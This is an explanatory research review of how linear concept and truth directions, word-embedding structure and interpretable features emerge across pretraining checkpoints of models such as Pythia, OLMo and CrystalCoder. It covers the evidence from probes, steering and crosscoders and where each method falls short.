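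The missing step comes from *normalization*, in which a transformer divides a vector by its length. Training makes the contributions of *France* and *Paris* nearly opposite, so they cancel in a true statement and leave a shorter vector than in a false one, where nothing cancels. Dividing by this shorter length makes whatever remains larger in true statements, including the marker for the position in the sequence, which is the same for every statement before normalization. A single threshold on that marker then separates true statements from false ones.

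Suppose that all the contributions in the simplified model have strength 1. The vector at the first attribute then has a squared length of 2 if the statement is true and 3 if it is false. Normalization therefore scales the position marker to 1/√2 = 0.71 for true statements and 1/√3 = 0.58 for false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that truth is linearly separable at this position with normalization but not without it. Normalization also makes the model's predictions sharper after true statements, because it leaves the scores for the next word larger than after false ones.

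This truth direction does not make the differences between true and false statements parallel. In the same example, the difference between "France, Paris" and "France, Tokyo" shares only the position marker with the corresponding difference for two unrelated countries. The cosine between these two differences is only 0.01, and it stays below 0.25 however strong the contributions become. A probe still separates true from false statements perfectly. Averaging over many facts cancels the parts specific to each one, so the average true vector minus the average false vector does point along the shared direction.

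In the trained model with learned embeddings, a probe did no better than guessing just before normalization and succeeded just after it, which matched the theory's main prediction. According to the theory, two gradient steps on predicting the first attribute and one on predicting the second are enough to produce the memorized facts and the cancelling contributions in a simplified model. In the actual run with fixed embeddings, the memorized facts appeared first and most of the cancelling contributions appeared later.

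Normalization is probably not the only way a truth direction can form. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers with feedforward layers on CounterFact, a collection of simple factual sentences. They again paired true sentences with true ones and false sentences with false ones. These models memorized the facts first and learned to separate true from false later, almost perfectly in the last layer by the end of training. Each model learned only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment does not show whether a single direction would work for many relations.

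### Truth in pretrained models

False context also affects Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained on ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues gave it sentences about the languages people speak and found that the probability of the correct ending was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear classifier separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers.

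At layer 11, they then subtracted the average vector of false sentences from that of true ones and added three times the result to every vector in the layer. This technique, called *steering*, tended to raise the probability of the correct ending, even after false sentences. This result is the most direct evidence in the three studies that a direction affects what a model does. But the experiment covered only one relation in a fully trained model, and it does not show how training produced the direction.

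Ravfogel and colleagues studied the time course using saved checkpoints of EleutherAI's open model Pythia-6.9B. Memorization again rose early and truth became easier to read out over a longer period, but the two phases overlapped. By step 20,000 of 143,000, the model completed 66% of the facts correctly, and most of the probe's eventual improvement had already occurred. The phases could overlap because the model keeps encountering new facts during training. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in this model. Instead, truth became gradually easier to read out over many layers.

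## Checkpoints: the token embeddings of public language models

Pythia-6.9B, the model in which Ravfogel and colleagues followed the truth direction, belongs to a series that the research group EleutherAI built to study how language models develop. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Each run had 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or 300 billion in total, and all models trained on the same text received it in the same order. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each model and released tools that recover the exact text used at every step.

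The Allen Institute for AI has released checkpoints of its OLMo models, the later of which were trained on trillions of tokens. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models has released checkpoints of ten GPT-2 models it trained, five small and five medium. Within each size, every model has a different random seed, so comparing them shows how much of a result is due to chance.

| Series | Training tokens | Tokens per step | Some of the earliest checkpoints |
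|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, small and medium | 209 billion | 0.5 million | steps 0, 10, 20, 40, 50 |
| Pythia, 70M to 12B | 300 billion | 2.1 million | steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then 1,000 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | about 4 trillion | about 4 million | steps 150, 600, 700, 850 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 5.9 trillion | about 4 million | steps 0, 1,000, 2,000 |

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) measures a GPT-2 checkpoint from step 10, after only five million tokens. The first OLMo 3 checkpoint after the random start comes after four billion tokens. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a special early release of 37 checkpoints for a smaller OLMo 2 model, but these are also 1,000 steps apart.

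### What the gaps between checkpoints hide

Pythia's public checkpoints jump from step 512 to step 1,000, a gap of a billion tokens. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) approximated every token's output vector, or unembedding, at 32 checkpoints as a sum of a few directions from one shared dictionary. They then measured how much those directions grew, shrank and rotated between checkpoints. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the change was greatest between step 512 and about step 1,600, a period in which the only public checkpoint is at step 1,000.

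Wide gaps between checkpoints also make it hard to tell which of two events came first. In the theory of word2vec-like models, the waiting time of a mode is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. If the saved steps double each time, two modes whose eigenvalues differ by less than a factor of two can rise between the same two checkpoints. Pythia's learning rate climbs until step 1,430. If it climbs steadily from zero, doubling the number of steps during this period quadruples the sum of the learning rates, so even modes whose eigenvalues differ by a factor of almost four could rise between the same two checkpoints. These factors are only a rough guide, because Pythia is trained with Adam, which rescales each update, and the theory doesn't include this rescaling.

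### Comparing distances between words

In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) studied 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of the original OLMo 7B. They used *representational similarity analysis*, which neuroscientists developed to compare two different descriptions of the same things, such as brain activity and a list of categories.

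The method starts with a table of distances between the model's vectors for every pair of words in a set. Papadimitriou and Prince ranked the coordinates of each vector from lowest to highest and defined the distance between two vectors as one minus the correlation between their rankings, so that a few very large coordinates could not dominate. Cosine and Euclidean distance gave nearly the same results in their tests of meaning. The next step is to make a second table of distances for the same words from an outside source, such as people's similarity ratings.

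The last step measures how closely the two tables match in how they rank word pairs by distance. *Kendall's τ* compares two word pairs at a time. If *car* and *truck* are closer together than *cup* and *idea* in both the model's table and the raters' table, that counts as an agreement. τ is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons. Four words form six pairs and therefore 15 comparisons, so 14 agreements and one disagreement give a τ of 13/15, or 0.87. Repeating the calculation at every checkpoint shows how the match changes during training.

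A perfect match does not require parallel differences. In the earlier example with close pairs, the two royal words are close together, as are the two common ones, and the two groups are far apart. If a table puts words of the same kind at distance 0 and all others at distance 1, the distances in this example fit it as well as any distances could, yet the two gender steps are perpendicular.

The usual version of τ, which corrects for ties, gives only 0.73 in this example because the outside table gives all pairs within a group the same value, while the model's distances vary. Scores against such yes-or-no tables therefore stay low even when the model groups the words perfectly, so their change over training is more informative than their size.

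### Word similarity forms in the first tenth of training

To test how well token embeddings capture meaning, Papadimitriou and Prince compared them with two sets of human ratings, SimLex-999 and WordSim-353, and with the distances between GloVe word vectors. In Pythia-12B, the match with SimLex-999 came close to its final level within 10,000 steps (21 billion tokens, or 7% of training).

The syntax tests measured whether words lie closer together if they share a part of speech, a Wiktionary tag (such as *transitive*), or a class in VerbNet, which groups verbs by the sentence patterns they allow. All three scores peaked at around 15% of training (about step 21,000, or 45 billion tokens), then settled at a lower level. Combining part of speech with the Wiktionary tags gave the best match, and that score rose more steadily and settled later. The results for OLMo were similar, except that its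 match with part of speech kept rising after the initial jump. Output embeddings behaved much like input embeddings.

The decline after the peak resembles the blurring of concept directions that theories of word embeddings and linear networks predict, but a lower score only means that words of the same class are less tightly grouped. If the model learned to separate kinds of nouns, for example, the score for part of speech could fall while the step from *car* to *cars* stayed parallel to the step from *dog* to *dogs*.

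He and colleagues found signs of meaning much earlier. They fitted linear probes to the unembeddings of Pythia-160M for 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy rose from 49.9% before training, where guessing would give 50%, to 87.4% at the end. The probes could detect all 35 categories by step 1,000, after 2.1 billion tokens, and accuracy for 33 of them rose most between steps 128 and 1,000. The probes were also more accurate than probes given only properties such as a token's frequency and length, so word frequency alone does not explain the result.

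The two dates are compatible because they mark different events. He et al. counted a category as readable once the probe's accuracy was modestly above its starting value, while Papadimitriou and Prince looked for the point where the match with people's ratings stopped improving. A few billion tokens are enough to separate animals from other things, but the distances between individual words take about ten times as long to settle.

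Training settings also affect this timing. He and colleagues trained three small models that differed only in the learning rate of the unembeddings. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the step at which a typical dictionary direction was strongest, from 128 to 64 to 32. The final losses were almost the same. The step at which word categories appear in Pythia therefore depends partly on its training settings and not only on English.

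### Frequent words settle first

Papadimitriou and Prince also compared the distances at each checkpoint with those at the end of the same model's training. They divided the thousand most frequent words into ten groups by frequency. The hundred most frequent words approached their final arrangement much faster than even the next hundred. Function words, such as *the* and *of*, settled before nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words are also among the most frequent, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of word class from that of frequency.

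Frequent words settle first because they appear more often. Papadimitriou and Prince found that rare words moved further per appearance. The loss updates an input embedding only when its token is in the current batch, but it updates the output vectors of all tokens at every step, because raising the probability of the right token means lowering the probability of the others. This may be why the two kinds of vector develop at different speeds. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger early changes in the output vectors than in the input embeddings of OLMo and Pythia models.

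By the end of training, only the hundred most frequent words had distances unrelated to their random starting distances. Less frequent words still showed some correlation. In one of the models that Lopardo and colleagues measured, the cosine between the input embeddings and their starting values was still about 0.75 after 50,000 steps. A vector with that cosine has 56% of its squared length along its random starting direction.

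These leftovers can make gender steps less parallel because they act as noise that differs from word to word. Suppose the learned part of every gender step is the same, with a squared length of 1, and each word's vector also contains a random leftover with squared length r. Each gender step then contains two leftovers, and the cosine between two steps is 1/(1 + 2r). This is 0.83 for r = 0.1 and 0.33 for r = 1. The gender steps of rare words could therefore be far less parallel than those of common words, even if the model had learned the same concept for both.

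### Late changes

Token embeddings keep moving long after their match with human ratings has levelled off. Papadimitriou and Prince compared all pairwise distances at step 20,000 with those at step 142,000 and found that the pairs that moved closest together were nearly all rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as *qubit* and *qubits*, *fermion* and *fermions*, and *manifold* and *manifolds*. Distances between words also increasingly reflected frequency throughout training, as common words moved toward other common words and rare words toward other rare ones.

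If rare plurals move closer to their singulars during training, the direction for number could change in two ways. If *qubit* and *qubits* converge because training removes the random parts of their embeddings, the difference between them may be mostly the shared plural step, and it would become more parallel to the differences for other pairs. If the model instead comes to treat the two words as nearly interchangeable, the plural step itself may shrink. The distances alone don't show which happens, but comparing *qubits* minus *qubit* with *cars* minus *car* at the two checkpoints would.

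### Whether grammar comes before meaning

In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) conclude that language models learn *morphology* (the choice between word forms such as *book* and *books*) before meaning. They studied six sizes of Pythia, the five small GPT-2 models, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.

Their test of morphology has 32 cases, each with a short prompt, a correct ending and an incorrect one. For example, they compared the probabilities a model gives to "books." and "book." after "I love". The full stop rules out continuations such as "I love book clubs", where "book" would be correct. To measure meaning, they took the cosine between a word's embedding at each checkpoint and its embedding at the end of training.

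| Model family | Correct forms begin to gain probability | Morphology levels off | Word embeddings level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | before 100 million tokens | 1 to 10 billion tokens | after 100 billion tokens |
| GPT-2 | by about 100 million tokens | about 10 billion tokens | – |
| OLMo 3 | before the first useful checkpoint | 10 to 100 billion tokens | about 2 trillion tokens |

At the end of training, both Pythia and OLMo 3 preferred the correct form by a factor of about 30 to 35. Training OLMo 2 further as a chatbot hardly changed its overall preference for correct forms.

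The early date for morphology is doubtful. One hundred million tokens is only about step 48 in Pythia. An untrained model gives each of its roughly 50,000 tokens about the same small probability, so the probability of *am* after *I* rises as soon as the model learns that *am* is a common word. Chang and Bergen found in 2022 that language models first predict words from their overall frequency, a result that He and colleagues cite. When He and colleagues tested whether Pythia-6.9B chooses *are* over *is* after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", its choices at step 512 were still no better than chance, although a probe could already read from its last hidden layer whether the subject was singular or plural. These prompts are harder than "I love", but the result suggests that the rise before step 48 has little to do with grammar.

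Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) provide better evidence for early morphology in *Crosscoding Through Time*. They looked for interpretable features inside language models and found simple word-form patterns after 128 million tokens and slightly more abstract ones, such as irregular plurals, after a billion. These results do not show that meaning comes later.

The measure of meaning has a more basic problem, because an embedding can keep moving without changing the relations between words. If all the vectors slowly rotated together, their geometry would stay the same, but each vector's cosine with its final position would rise until the rotation stopped. This could explain why the vectors level off only after 100 billion tokens, although Papadimitriou and Prince found that similarity had nearly settled by 21 billion.

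The length of the training run may also determine when the vectors level off. Pythia's level off at 100 billion tokens, a third of its total. OLMo 3's level off at two trillion, which is also about a third if its first training stage had the 5.9 trillion tokens that Shirin Abkenar and colleagues report. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates* gives about 10 trillion, which would make the fraction a fifth. Developers usually lower the learning rate as a run proceeds, and this makes the vectors stop changing whatever they represent. OLMo 3 probably did not need twenty times as much text as Pythia to learn what common words mean.

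Some differences between models are likely to be chance. Three of the five GPT-2 models failed an example test that the other two passed. Pythia-6.9B preferred "Smiles indicate happy" to "Smiles indicate happiness", although smaller models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters got it right. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models are more easily misled by how often *smiles* and *happy* occur together. With so few sentences, the result could also be peculiar to one prompt. Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo 2 all preferred "This book is my" to "This book is mine", presumably because "is my" is much more common.

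The paper's test of divergence calls for similar caution. In this test, a model has to pick the three most different words from a list of ten. In one example, OLMo 3 increasingly favoured the right answer during training and Pythia did not, which the researchers attribute to OLMo 3 being trained on much more text. Across 16 lists, however, both families gave an average of about a twelfth of the probability to the ten most divergent of the 120 possible triples, which is what guessing would give.

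### No measurements of parallel differences

As of October 2026, no published study appears to track analogy accuracy, or the mean cosine of difference vectors, in a language model's token embeddings across checkpoints. Parallel differences do exist in finished models. *All or None* (2024) gives the example of *easy* minus *easiest* and *lucky* minus *luckiest* in the unembeddings. It also proves that, within the part of the space that affects predictions, two differences are parallel exactly when the log-odds between the words of one pair are proportional to those of the other pair across contexts. The theorem applies to any set of weights, so researchers could check this condition at each checkpoint.

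Word frequency would complicate such a measurement. When a model has learned little besides how common each word is, its output vectors differ mainly along one direction, from common to rare. If *king* is more common than *queen* and *man* more common than *woman*, the steps from *king* to *queen* and from *man* to *woman* both point toward rare words and are nearly parallel, although the model has learned nothing about gender. A high mean cosine at step 100 could therefore be an effect of frequency. Shuffling the words into false pairs would reveal this, because *king* minus *woman* and *man* minus *queen* would be just as parallel. One could also choose pairs whose two words are equally common.

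The input embeddings start as fairly large random vectors, which would at first hide a small shared step and keep the mean cosine close to zero. A late rise in the mean cosine could therefore mean either that the model learned the concept late or that the random part took a long time to fade.

### The predicted order of modes remains untested

If language models learned their token embeddings as word2vec-like models do, they would learn strong co-occurrence modes first. Analogies would then begin to work early in training, since Korchinski and colleagues found that the strongest modes of a Wikipedia co-occurrence table already support many of them. The checkpoint results roughly match this prediction. Broad categories become readable within a few billion tokens, while the relations between rare technical words are still changing at the end of training. But rare words also receive fewer updates,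 which would produce much the same sequence even if the modes were not learned in order of strength.

In the simplified theory, which uses a word2vec-like model with small starting weights, each mode grows by the same factor for every word at once because all word pairs count equally. If that were true of Pythia, common and rare words would approach their final arrangement together. Instead, the hundred most frequent words approach it earlier, which suggests that frequency weighting matters in real language models and that concept directions should become visible earlier among common words. The random remainders in the input embeddings also conflict with the theory's assumption of small starting weights.

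It is also unclear which co-occurrence table a language model's embeddings would follow. In Karkada and colleagues' experiments, which counted neighbours over wide windows, the strongest modes were topics. Pythia's embeddings seem to reflect which words can replace each other more than which words share a topic. WordSim includes pairs of similar things, such as *car* and *truck*, and pairs that are only related, such as *car* and *road*. Papadimitriou and Prince found that Pythia's final embeddings had a correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings for similar pairs but only 0.21 for related ones, compared with 0.59 and 0.50 for GloVe. The strongest modes in Pythia may therefore concern word class and word form, in which case an early appearance of morphology would not contradict the theory.

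Nobody appears to have tested the predicted order directly on the checkpoints of a language model, although the materials are public. Researchers could count co-occurrences in the Pile, compute the modes for narrow and wide windows, and measure how far the embeddings spread the words along each mode at each Pythia checkpoint. This would show whether stronger modes grow first after accounting for word frequency, and whether the gender steps become parallel when the modes that carry gender appear. Repeating the test on the five small GPT-2 models would show whether the order is the same from different random starts.

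## Checkpoints: concept directions in hidden layers

A token's embedding is the same wherever the token appears. Its vector in a hidden layer also depends on the text before it, so hidden vectors can represent things that no single token determines, such as whether the next verb should be plural. Researchers usually estimate when a model learned such a concept by training a new linear probe on the hidden vectors of every checkpoint and finding where probe accuracy rises most steeply.

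### What a rising probe score can mean

With this method, both the model and the probe change from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose the probe must tell nouns from verbs. If training moves the vectors of *dog*, *table* and *eat* apart for any reason, the probe can more easily memorize from its labelled examples that *dog* and *table* are nouns and *eat* is a verb. Its accuracy then rises even if the noun vectors share no feature that distinguishes them from verb vectors. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) object that dating the formation of concepts this way assumes that a probe's score reflects the model's own learning, which nobody has independently validated.

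The usual correction is the *control task*, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. It gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe trained on these labels can succeed only by memorizing words. *Selectivity* is the real probe's accuracy minus this control probe's accuracy. If the real probe improves from 85% to 90% between two checkpoints and the control probe improves from 60% to 70%, selectivity falls from 25 points to 20.

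The correction can also be too strong. When Wang and colleagues probed for the distance between a word and the word it depends on grammatically, selectivity stayed negative. This distance varies from sentence to sentence, so it is harder to learn than a control label that never varies.

Even a selective probe shows only that information about a concept is present. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information, or whether next-token training was acting on the concept at that time.

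### Which directions the loss is sensitive to

Wang and colleagues therefore add a gradient-based measure. At each position in a text, the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden vector points in the direction in which a small change to that vector would raise the loss fastest. They sampled 1,000 sequences of Wikipedia text, computed this gradient at up to eight positions in each, and measured how much of the gradients' total squared length lay along the directions a probe uses.

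A probe that distinguishes 16 parts of speech uses 15 directions. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, so 15 random directions would capture about 1.5% of the total on average. The control probe provides a better baseline, because it uses equally many directions and was trained on the same words. The measure, called *Concept Energy*, is then

Concept Energy = log₂ (share captured by the real probe's directions / share captured by the control probe's directions)

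If the real probe's directions captured 1.7% and the control probe's 1.3%, Concept Energy would be 0.39. That is close to the median for parts of speech, which was 0.38 from step 64 onward. Other concepts had smaller values. The median was 0.20 for broad classes of nouns and 0.10 for classes of verbs, which correspond to real-probe shares 15% and 7% larger than the control's.

The study covered twelve concepts at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Five concepts were statistics, such as how common a token is or how strongly it is associated with the previous one, four concerned syntax, and three concerned meaning. In Pythia-1B, only 59% of the measurements were positive during the first 32 steps, compared with 90% from step 64 onward. For most of the concepts concerning syntax and meaning, Concept Energy peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 (roughly 0.1 to 2 billion tokens).

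To compare this with readability, Wang and colleagues dated each concept twice, by the first clear peak in its Concept Energy and by the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity. The peak usually came first, but this depends on how one dates the energy. The table gives the number of concepts whose Concept Energy date came before, with or after the rise in selectivity.

| Date used for Concept Energy | Pythia-410M: before / with / after | Pythia-1B: before / with / after |
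|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest value | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total accumulated | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

Wang and colleagues chose the first peak because their hypothesis concerns the first time the loss becomes sensitive to a concept. But this choice favours early dates, especially when a curve is noisy. Each of the five statistical concepts uses a single direction. For Pythia-410M, Wang and colleagues estimate that chance alone moves the Concept Energy of one direction by about 0.21, which is more than the median of 0.11 for one of these concepts. The safest reading is that the loss is often sensitive to a concept's directions by the time a probe can read the concept well, and sometimes earlier.

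These dates don't show when a concept helped lower the loss, because Concept Energy only measures how sensitive the loss is to the concept's direction. Because it squares the gradients, it also counts them in full when they point in opposite directions at different positions, even though they may largely cancel in the weight update. Nearly half of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and some peaks came long after the probe's score had levelled off. Wang and colleagues suggest that a concept may need continual reinforcement or that the model may learn it in several episodes. The model could also have begun to use an existing direction for new predictions, which would make the loss sensitive to it again.

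### Readable before the model behaves accordingly

For subject–verb agreement, Wang and colleagues could compare the probe's results with the verb forms the model chose. In Pythia-410M, the probe's selectivity rose fastest at about step 300 and Concept Energy peaked at about step 360, close enough to count as simultaneous. The model's accuracy at choosing the right verb form rose fastest later, between steps 1,000 and 2,000. This fits the earlier observation that Pythia-6.9B still chose between *is* and *are* at random at step 512, although a probe could already detect whether the subject was singular or plural.

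However, part of that gap may come from the probe. A classifier that saw only the last word before the verb predicted the verb's number with 84.7% accuracy, and the probe didn't beat it until about step 1,000. Before then, the probe may have relied mostly on that last word, while the model's behaviour depends on finding the true subject. So the information needed for agreement may have become readable only shortly before the model's choices improved.

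A concept can also stay readable after it stops dominating the output. The predictions of Pythia-410M were closest to word frequency at step 256, and those of Pythia-1B at step 128. Both models' predictions then came to depend on context, but a probe could still read each token's frequency from their hidden vectors.

### When adding a direction begins to change the output

Steering tests a direction more directly than a probe does, because it changes the hidden vectors and checks the effect on the generated text. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) steered checkpoints taken every 15,000 steps from CrystalCoder, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They first trained each checkpoint briefly on dialogues. Without this step, a model answered an insult with text about a band from New Zealand, which had no emotion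 to rate.

They extracted directions for anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust. For anger, they used 256 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair described an event that would make someone angry, such as a person cutting in line, and the other described an event that fits a different emotion. Both ended with a phrase about the intensity of the emotion. For each pair, they subtracted one prompt's hidden vector at the last token from the other's. They used the first principal component of these differences as the anger direction.

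A layer's score is the inner product of its direction with the hidden vectors of new prompts. During the first 48% of training, the anger scores looked like noise in every layer. After 68% of training, they exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers, and the high scores later spread to more layers. The scores for other emotions followed a similar pattern, as did those in Amber, a second model of the same size. Each prompt names its emotion twice, the second time just before the final position, so part of the anger direction may represent the word *anger* rather than the emotion.

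To steer the model, She and colleagues multiplied the direction by 40 and added it in the top ten layers. ChatGPT rated how angry the replies were, using a steered reply from the finished chat model as the standard for a score of 10. Steering had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which the ratings rose sharply. Anger and fear became steerable first. Surprise, disgust and sadness followed, but their results were still inconclusive at the end.

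The study doesn't establish why some emotions became steerable earlier than others. In a two-dimensional map of the hidden vectors, the earlier emotions formed more distinct clusters. More distinct clusters would give a better direction, but that doesn't explain why training separated anger from the other emotions sooner than sadness. The study didn't test, for example, whether the training text mentions anger more often or whether the prompts represent anger better.

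### A sudden change, or a threshold

The directions changed abruptly around the time steering began to work. She and colleagues compared each emotion's direction in layer 28 across checkpoints and found a sudden drop in cosine similarity, which tended to come earlier for emotions that became steerable earlier. The drop suggests that the procedure had been finding some other stable difference between the prompts until the emotion became the larger difference. If the early directions had been noise, different at every checkpoint, their cosines would have been low from the start.

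The sharp rise in the ratings is weaker evidence of a sudden change inside the model, because steering has a threshold. When She and colleagues added the happiness direction to the last five or seven layers of the finished chat model at strength 40, its reply to an insult hardly changed, but adding it to the last eleven made the reply enthusiastic. If a direction improves gradually during training while the steering strength stays fixed, the effect can therefore still appear all at once.

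Steering toward correct answers also worked only late in training. She and colleagues extracted a direction from the difference between correct and incorrect answers for each of four sets of multiple-choice questions. Adding this direction lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones. On two of the sets, steering helped only at the final checkpoint.

### Why readability and steerability can come apart

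The available evidence suggests that concepts become readable well before they become steerable. CrystalCoder could express anger in response to a prompt before steering could make it do so. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 study by Qian and colleagues in which probes could separate concepts related to trustworthiness early in pretraining. But She and colleagues trained no probes, so the timings for readability and steerability come from different concepts and methods. Their separation score rose at about the same time as steerability.

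One reason to expect a delay is geometric. A probe needs only a boundary that separates the two classes, while steering adds the same vector to many different hidden vectors. In the crossed pairs from the start of this report, a probe separates male from female words perfectly, although the gender steps are far from parallel. The average step from male to female is (0, 2). Adding it to *man*, at (−3, −1), gives (−3, 1), the position of *queen*. This changes the gender as intended, but it also changes the status from commoner to royal. One vector would change gender and nothing else only if the steps were parallel.

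The same example would pass a test that checked only whether the output had become female, so successful steering does not prove parallel structure.

She and colleagues also have more direct evidence on whether the differences become parallel. Early in training, the first principal component of the 256 differences accounted for about as much variation as each of the next four, but it became increasingly dominant later. As in the Gram matrices of word pairs, if the 256 differences have equal length and any two of them have cosine c, their strongest common direction accounts for almost exactly a fraction c of their total squared length. We would therefore expect the first component to grow if the differences were becoming more parallel.

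This reasoning holds only if the analysis keeps the average difference. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which would remove the step that all the pairs share, and She and colleagues don't specify which version they used. They report that using the average difference as the direction can give similar scores. This supports their account of when the emotions separate, but it doesn't show what the growing component measures.

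### Dictionaries shared by many checkpoints

Probes and steering require the researcher to choose a concept in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a dictionary of directions, called *features*, and approximates each hidden vector as a sum of only a few of them. A feature may correspond to a word, a grammatical role or nothing a person can name.

One could train a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, but it would then be hard to follow a feature through training. Even dictionaries that differ only in their random seed contain partly different features, so matching them is error-prone, as He and colleagues note. A *crosscoder* avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It reads the same text with every checkpoint and approximates the hidden vectors as

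hidden vector at checkpoint c ≈ f₁ d₁(c) + f₂ d₂(c) + … + constant

Here f₁ is the strength of the first feature on the current token. This strength is the same for all checkpoints, but the feature's direction d₁(c) can change between them. The length of d₁(c) indicates how much the feature contributes at checkpoint c. If a feature's direction has length 0.05 after a billion tokens and 0.8 after four billion, the feature formed between those two checkpoints.

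The strengths come from the hidden vectors of all checkpoints together, so later checkpoints help determine where a feature is active. A small but nonzero length at an early checkpoint therefore means the hidden vectors there already correlate with a distinction that may be clear only at later checkpoints.

### From word endings to grammatical classes

*Crosscoding Through Time* applies the method to the middle layers of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, which have about a billion parameters each. Each crosscoder has 16,384 features and covers two or three checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints at which the hidden vectors or the model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement had changed markedly. In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens.

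The length of a feature's direction doesn't reveal whether the feature affects the model's answers. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated how much setting a feature to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form. Dividing the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the sum over all three gives shares that add up to 1. These are the shares for some of the features in Pythia:

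| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending *-ists*, as in *elitists* | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun *woman* | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as *students* | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Names and titles of several words | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular words and endings mattered most early, and features for whole grammatical classes became more important later. The set of important features kept changing after accuracy levelled off at about 4 billion tokens, so a model can change how it produces its answers while its accuracy stays flat. The checkpoints date these changes only roughly, since a feature that first matters at the 286-billion-token checkpoint could have formed at any time after the previous checkpoint. The features' effects are estimates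 from gradients, and their descriptions come from people reading the passages on which each feature was strongest.

In BLOOM, many early features were specific to one language, such as one that responded to the main verb only in English sentences. Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten most important features for number agreement in six languages after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens and was clearly larger at 341 billion. Much of Hindi's overlap with the other languages came from punctuation features. A feature that serves several languages is closer to a shared concept direction than one tied to a word ending, but the overlap alone doesn't show that the step from singular to plural is the same in each language.

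In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) also used crosscoders to follow features through pretraining. They found that most features begin to form around one particular point in training and that more complex patterns emerge later. By tracing how individual features contribute to the output, they also linked changes in the features to task performance. Both studies support a progression from simple to complex features. However, simple features such as word endings occur more often in text than many complex patterns, so the order may partly reflect how much training each feature received.

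### Why a feature is not yet a parallel step

A crosscoder may find a feature that is active on female words such as *woman* and *queen*. Each word's hidden vector also contains features of its own, which make the gender steps less parallel, just as random leftovers do in token embeddings. If every word has one private feature of length 1, and these are all perpendicular, the cosine between two gender steps is 0.11 when the female feature has length 0.5, 0.33 when it has length 1 and 0.67 when it has length 2. In all three cases, a probe could use the female feature to separate the words without error, but the steps become nearly parallel only once that feature is much stronger than the private ones. A crosscoder could therefore first find the feature long before the steps become nearly parallel.

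The table lists a Pythia feature for the singular noun *woman*, and another Pythia feature responds to the string *man*, including in words such as *manned*. These two features could help the model predict a singular verb even if it has no direction for gender.

A crosscoder can also miss a shared direction that exists in the model. Ge and colleagues developed a version, which He and colleagues adopted for output vectors, that penalizes features according to how often they are active. This discourages broadly used features, such as a gender or number direction that applies to thousands of words. The crosscoder may split such a direction into narrower features, for example one for female relatives and one for female titles, even if the underlying steps are parallel.

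### The closest thing to a direct measurement

No published study appears to report the mean cosine between the difference vectors of word pairs in a language model's hidden layers during pretraining. The nearest measurement, in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), uses sentences and covers 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, from step 0 to step 36,000.

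The study covers six areas of morality: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each area has 32 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. For each area, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to separate the moral sentences from the neutral ones and used the probe's weights as the area's direction. The table gives the mean cosine between the six directions, averaged over layers 6 to 15, and the mean accuracy of the probes.

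| Training step | Mean cosine | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

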